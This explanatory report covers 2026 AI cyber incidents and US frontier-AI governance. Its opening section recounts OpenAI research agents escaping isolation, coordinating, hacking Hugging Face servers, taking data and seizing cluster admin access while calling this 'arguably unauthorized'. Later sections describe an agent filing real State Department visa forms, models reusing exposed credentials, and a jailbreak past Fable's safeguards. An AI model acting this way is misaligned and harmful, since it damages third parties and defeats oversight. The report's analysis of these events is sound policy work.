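The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August. The test consisted of 898 tasks in which an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a flag. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks they discussed with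 each other, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents eventually ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the flag, but they had read a public description of the test and wrongly inferred that OpenAI's version would require more. Their reasoning logs include a remark that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the agents continued.

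OpenAI was slow to notice. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know how much those earlier observations mattered. They repaired the system and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were online again, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that led to their discovery until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had told the public. OpenAI then quarantined the research model and delayed some of its training runs.

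### From misuse to loss of control

Officials had considered loss of control before July 2026, but mostly as a future possibility. In his 2023 order, Biden asked about models that might copy themselves, and the head of MI5 raised the subject of loss of control in October 2025. The July incident was an actual case with a named victim. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and said it showed that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

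The incident also exposed a gap in the usual precautions against misuse. Refusals, filters and account monitoring restrict what customers can do with a model, and a programme like Glasswing chooses those customers carefully. None of this helped with the research model, because it had no customers. A government check just before release would not have helped either, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model. The danger arose inside the company, during the kind of test that officials had been encouraging companies to run.

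The incident began much like an accident in a laboratory that handles dangerous materials. OpenAI had told the models to break into software and had weakened their inclination to refuse, so it is not very surprising that they broke into software. Nothing in OpenAI's account requires the agents to have been hostile towards Hugging Face. But nobody had given them Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI neither foresaw the attack nor noticed it for over a week. For officials concerned with the damage, it makes little difference whether the agents acted from malice or from an excessive focus on passing a test.

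Further disclosures made the case look less like an isolated event. In late July, OpenAI said its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. By September, Martin had reported that models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

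The Hugging Face attack involved previously unknown flaws and required considerable skill. Most of the other cases apparently did not, so officials can learn less from them about how capable the models were than about how poorly the companies had isolated them. Officials can also more easily require companies to improve isolation than to make their models less capable.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead called for "broad access to AI for every defender". The company had analysed the attack largely with its own AI, using open-source models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported a similar argument from OpenAI, that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Both companies have a commercial interest in wide access to AI. Still, the incident shows that models anyone can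 download helped a victim analyse an attack, and restricting them could take that help away from defenders.

### Were criminals using these capabilities?

For months, officials did not see the increase in hacking that one would expect if AI had made it so much easier. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, said much the same. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He worried that attackers could now find and use, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years, though he did not think that AI had led to new kinds of attack.

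Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This need not contradict the earlier statement, since criminals may have been using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

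The NCSC attributed the rise in attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to companies' hosted models. The attackers were mostly not using models like Mythos, which had alarmed officials most. Restricting frontier models may still delay criminals from getting better ones.

### The hardest test

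After Mythos beat both of AISI's ranges, the institute needed one that would take longer to beat. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for the model to find, and its designers followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether a model could discover a way through such a network by itself.

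The institute published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, never succeeded.

| Model | AISI's report | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
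| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For the first time in its ranges, AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

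As in April, nobody was defending the network, so the models' 23 successes in 23 completed runs do not show how often they would succeed against a team that could detect them and shut them out. A mistake in the setup also gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. The mistake is unlikely to explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the results do not reflect what the public version would do. Such a test measures the most that a thief, a careless developer or someone with a perfect jailbreak could get from the model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to jailbreak Astra for hacking, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still did not refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI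 relies on its other safeguards to catch those.

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the agency's advice to technical staff as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours.

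A separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular suggests that these models still have limits. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges at four levels of difficulty. According to its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite".

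## What review of new models has the United States set up?

The American system of reviewing new AI models began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in private on 2 June 2026. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, which asked AI developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited top AI executives when Trump rejected the draft, hours before the signing.

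The same administration had repealed Biden's reporting duties on its first day. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the change of approach largely to Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber then added to the concern in Washington. The order still opens by crediting deregulation with the industry's growth, but then acknowledges that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations".

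The objections to the May draft came from people close to the industry. The lobbying firm BGR cites a report that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had raised concerns (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). One fear was that companies would have to wait too long. An earlier outline had given the government 90 days with each model, and according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing*, Trump put off signing because he worried that this would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. Ninety days is a long time in this market, where OpenAI had matched the first version of Mythos on Britain's hacking tests within weeks.

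The final order kept the review but gave the critics a shorter one, cutting the period from 90 days to 30. It is less clear when the cut was made or how much else changed. BGR and Washington Technology describe the June order as a scaled-back version of the May draft. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled signing. Both descriptions could be right, since the cut changes one number in a text of several pages.

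### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Treasury was probably included because of the worry about banks.

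The agencies first had to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate".

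Publishing such tests could let a developer train a model to do well or badly on them, and might reveal which attacks the NSA thinks are feasible. But keeping them secret means outsiders can't check whether officials have treated two similar models alike. Trump's order also has a narrow category of covered frontier models, which would exclude a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. Biden's 2023 order dealt with biological weapons and self-copying as well as hacking.

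Under the order, a developer can choose to ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from that release, although news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. If those partners then use the model for a month before the public does, the government will have had it for up to two months. Officials must protect the company's secrets during that time, including from government insiders.

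The developer and the government then work together to choose the trusted partners. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Anthropic had done something similar with Project Glasswing, but now officials help choose the partners. This is probably the part of section 3 that matters most to a company's business, because customers value early access to a much better model and the government has a say in who gets it.

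Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials cannot cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against two Anthropic models later that month without contradicting the order.

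The Congressional Research Service identified several ways a voluntary review could miss dangers. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Participation also has drawbacks for a company, since officials may ask probing questions about its training data and how it built the model. Collecting sensitive details of the most capable models in one place would also make the government's systems an attractive target.

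### What Memorandum 11 adds

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June, deals mainly with the government as a customer of AI companies. It gives the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. In May, the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum.

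The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces rely on (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year.

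The memorandum also directs the NSA and other agencies to help willing companies protect their technology, for instance by sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff and running joint attack exercises. One of the threats it names is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers to gain some of that model's abilities without stealing its weights.

The memorandum also repealed Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had divided the testing of frontier models among agencies by type of harm. The new one calls for standard testing methods and a classified annex, which may cover some of the same testing. But its public provisions on testing mostly concern whether systems the government uses are reliable and controllable, and they do not replace Biden's instruction to the Energy Department to test models for nuclear and radiological risks. CAISI still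 had its role under the 2025 Action Plan, so the repeal did not end federal testing for weapons risks, but it removed the clearest public assignment of who should do it.

### Limited releases before there was a framework

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request on 26 June, when the agencies still had more than a month to design the framework. By mid-July they had about two weeks left, and officials were already choosing which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The order's procedure, with a secret threshold, a 30-day window and a joint choice of partners, was not yet due to be in place. Officials seem instead to have negotiated privately, using the order's ideas before anyone had written the rules. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had called their analysis of the order and its background "AI Governance by Phone Call", as Pompilio notes,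 and the phrase fits the following weeks well.

The order also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, by 2 July to deal with the many software flaws that models like Mythos can find. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair and get it to the people who run the software. If several companies scan the same program independently, they may waste effort on the same flaws while other programs go unchecked. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm the flaws and decide which repairs should come first.

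AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. A week after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically ask for money for the clearinghouse. The order also doesn't address the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency helps run the clearinghouse, but it also breaks into foreign networks, and unrepaired flaws can help it do that.

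### The August framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration's AI framework was final and would be discussed with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it.

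There is a security reason to keep the tests secret, but it is harder to see one for withholding the rest, such as how a company applies, how long officials have to respond and what happens if the two sides disagree about a trusted partner. A smaller developer that had not seen the draft would have struggled to plan a release around it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, expected the process to influence how companies develop advanced AI even though many of its details were confidential.

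The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner listed several questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute relies on early access to American models for its tests.

### Is it licensing in practice?

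Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The White House calls it voluntary and can cite the clause in section 3. One way to judge between them is to compare the system with a licence, which requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalises it for going ahead without permission.

The events of June and July support Conner's view on permission. Anthropic spoke of the administration's approval, OpenAI limited a finished product because officials asked it to, and officials then had a say over individual customers. The order doesn't mention penalties. But the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so every developer knew that the government was able and willing to stop a release by other means, which made its requests hard to refuse.

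Still, the companies' cooperation doesn't prove that officials coerced them. Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful, and had withheld Mythos from the public in April, before there was any order. OpenAI and Anthropic may also want good relations with the government because it is a large customer. The clearest evidence of coercion would be a company that refused a request, released its model anyway and then suffered for it.

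In the summer of 2026, the review of these two companies' strongest models was closer to licensing than to a voluntary program. But the system as a whole does not fit the term "licensing" well, because developers could not count on published criteria, a deadline for decisions or a way to appeal, which ordinary licensing systems usually have. The order also leaves developers free to stay out, so the public does not get the main benefit of licensing, the assurance that every dangerous product has gone through the same check.

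Some of the pressure for formal rules came from the industry. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, including testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-deployment evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The request may be sincere, and OpenAI had recently had to explain how its own models came to attack Hugging Face. It is also in the company's interest, since a national law would bind its competitors and be more predictable than negotiating each release with the White House.

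### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

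- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways, which several companies' models had done during tests that summer. The accord covers more than Order 14409 because its controls also apply during training, while the order's review begins shortly before release. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures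 into law.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their work. The new term keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), so for now it covers the same systems as before. The change is therefore not an official finding that the models are now cleverer than people. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress.

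A few days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on his social media platform, Truth Social. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees frontier models largely as a security matter, although the task force is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups.

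The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The government is therefore considering biological risks and loss of control again, though neither counts towards making a model "covered" under Order 14409.

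In November, the Associated Press reported that a White House office had asked staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to report to it informally (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, belongs to the Commerce Department, and the report raised concerns about its independence. The concern is reasonable even if nobody has interfered with a result, because a company in a dispute with the White House will trust an unfavourable test less if the testers report to the White House.

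Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force's leaders and company executives agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Companies are to hire their outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have kept their promises, but the accord is still nonbinding, and how useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors can see and whether anyone outside the company reads their findings.

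### Reporting incidents

The task force's other early project began with an accident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

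The harm was trivial, but officials learned of the episode only because Anthropic reported it. The task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its October meeting, the task force assigned Michael to design a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

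The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The task force had said that companies "must" report, but the agencies' written guidance let companies decide whether to. A clear duty to report would need to define an incident, which is hard. A broad definition would give officials too many reports of agents opening the wrong web page, and a narrow one might have excluded the agents at OpenAI that exchanged messages in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

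To encourage reporting, the task force was urging agencies by mid-November to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent. As in other industries, the reasoning is that companies will admit less if they expect punishment for every admission. But a company could also escape the consequences of serious carelessness by reporting it promptly. That risk depends largely on whether the protection covers only the information in the report or also the conduct that led to the incident.

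### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing some of these promises with law. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. It also describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft with provisions on transparency and on security testing of frontier models. In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that another House bill, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

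An AI safety bill in the Senate may have better prospects because Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on it in September with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. People familiar with the talks said an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted the effort (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

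On 19 November, 26 House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, citing the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosures about its own models. Seven of the founders are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers this notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. A caucus is an informal group that cannot pass legislation, so its main use is to build support for bills.

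The most detailed alternative to the current system is an unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Under it, the United States would treat AI models much as it treats nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The government would publish the scale within six months.

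Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. The proposal borrows this arrangement from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Developers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would face further rules, including requirements to have their systems independently tested before deployment and to disclose known risks. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

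The biggest improvement over Order 14409 is in timing. An examiner inside OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' messages and asked why the tests were continuing. A published scale would also let companies and the public know what the government considers dangerous, even if the test questions stayed secret.

The comparison with pathogens is limited because a stored virus stays about as dangerous over time, while a model may become more capable when someone gives it better tools or a larger budget, as Britain's tests of Mythos suggested. Officials would have to reassess models repeatedly, and they would need many examiners who understood the technology well enough to disagree with the people building it.

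Outside groups also want Congress to go further than voluntary review. On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding, government-written safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also asked Congress to let states go beyond any federal standard. The signatories feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker national ones.

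### State laws

Unlike the federal arrangements, state laws impose binding duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is small for a company of this size, so publicity and the threat of further enforcement may influence developers more than the fine.

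A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster points out that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The White House accord calls for outside auditors a year earlier but, unlike the Illinois law, is not legally binding.

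## Why did a US order take two released models offline in June 2026?

Ten days after President Trump signed Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

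Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. One of its main protections was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model from answering when a request looks like hacking. The case for releasing Fable 5 depended largely on its safeguards, because without them the public would have had something close to Mythos 5.

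A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the upcoming release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) adds that the government had a preview of the model and that Anthropic worked with officials to reduce the risks.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

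Within days of the release, Amazon researchers testing Fable found a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks, and he did so that day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also said the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

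Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. It is unclear whether Jassy expected one, or whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share the details.

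The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on the Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat." Either way, barely a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the formal order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

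Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

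### How a limit on foreigners became a ban for everyone

American export rules mostly work from a public list of items that need a licence for certain destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can bypass that list with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs.

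The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. NVIDIA received some as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the letters often come before broader public restrictions. Lutnick's letter was much wider than the earlier ones, requiring a licence before Anthropic could send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

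Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any company incorporated abroad. The rules can apply even when a foreign person is in the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's citizenship or immigration status. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe course was to turn the models off for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that restricting staff could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

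Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the models offline for Americans too, and chose export controls knowing they would have that effect. The sequence of events supports this, since officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether before the letter arrived, and nobody has reported them asking for a way to exclude foreigners.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

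Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

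That regulation fits only part of the order. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services. But a risk from Chinese intelligence does not readily explain why a user in Canada should need a licence, and the firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* starts from the deemed export rule, which applies when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person. In 2016 the bureau explained that a release has to reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item, or merely having potential access to it, isn't necessarily enough. A Fable user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design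 or source code. If that is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States.

When people abroad use the model, it never leaves Anthropic's servers, so their use may not count as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The vote suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked that power, though Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

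The government would probably cite the risk of distillation, in which a rival copies much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions. If that is possible, Commerce could argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because it has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copied its models' abilities this way.

Harvard Law Review answers this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a converted form called object code. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it better justifies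 limiting bulk use by a foreign laboratory than stopping one foreign student from asking for help with an essay.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as working attack code. Answers do reach the user, so this argument avoids the problem about release. However, the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer. To justify blocking every answer in order to stop the dangerous ones, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, the point on which the two sides disagreed.

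Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, but he was writing before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view looks stronger now that the letter is public, because Lutnick did not limit the order to the countries named in the regulation or explain how access counts as an export.

Courts have not settled the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. It said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual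 right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the export control statute. Legion also argued that the model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some other controls on foreign dealings.

No court appears to have issued a public ruling. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and courts generally won't decide a dispute when there is nothing left to stop. Legion could reply that the department has kept the option of reimposing the controls.

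Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked for the legal basis, sending Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard.

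Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the process used for licence applications, S&P Global (2026) reports. The four members had asked about the separate process for identifying an emerging technology, so his testimony does not settle whether the department followed the act.

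### What had Amazon found?

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers, by wording their prompts in a certain way, got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. They disagree about how much this mattered.

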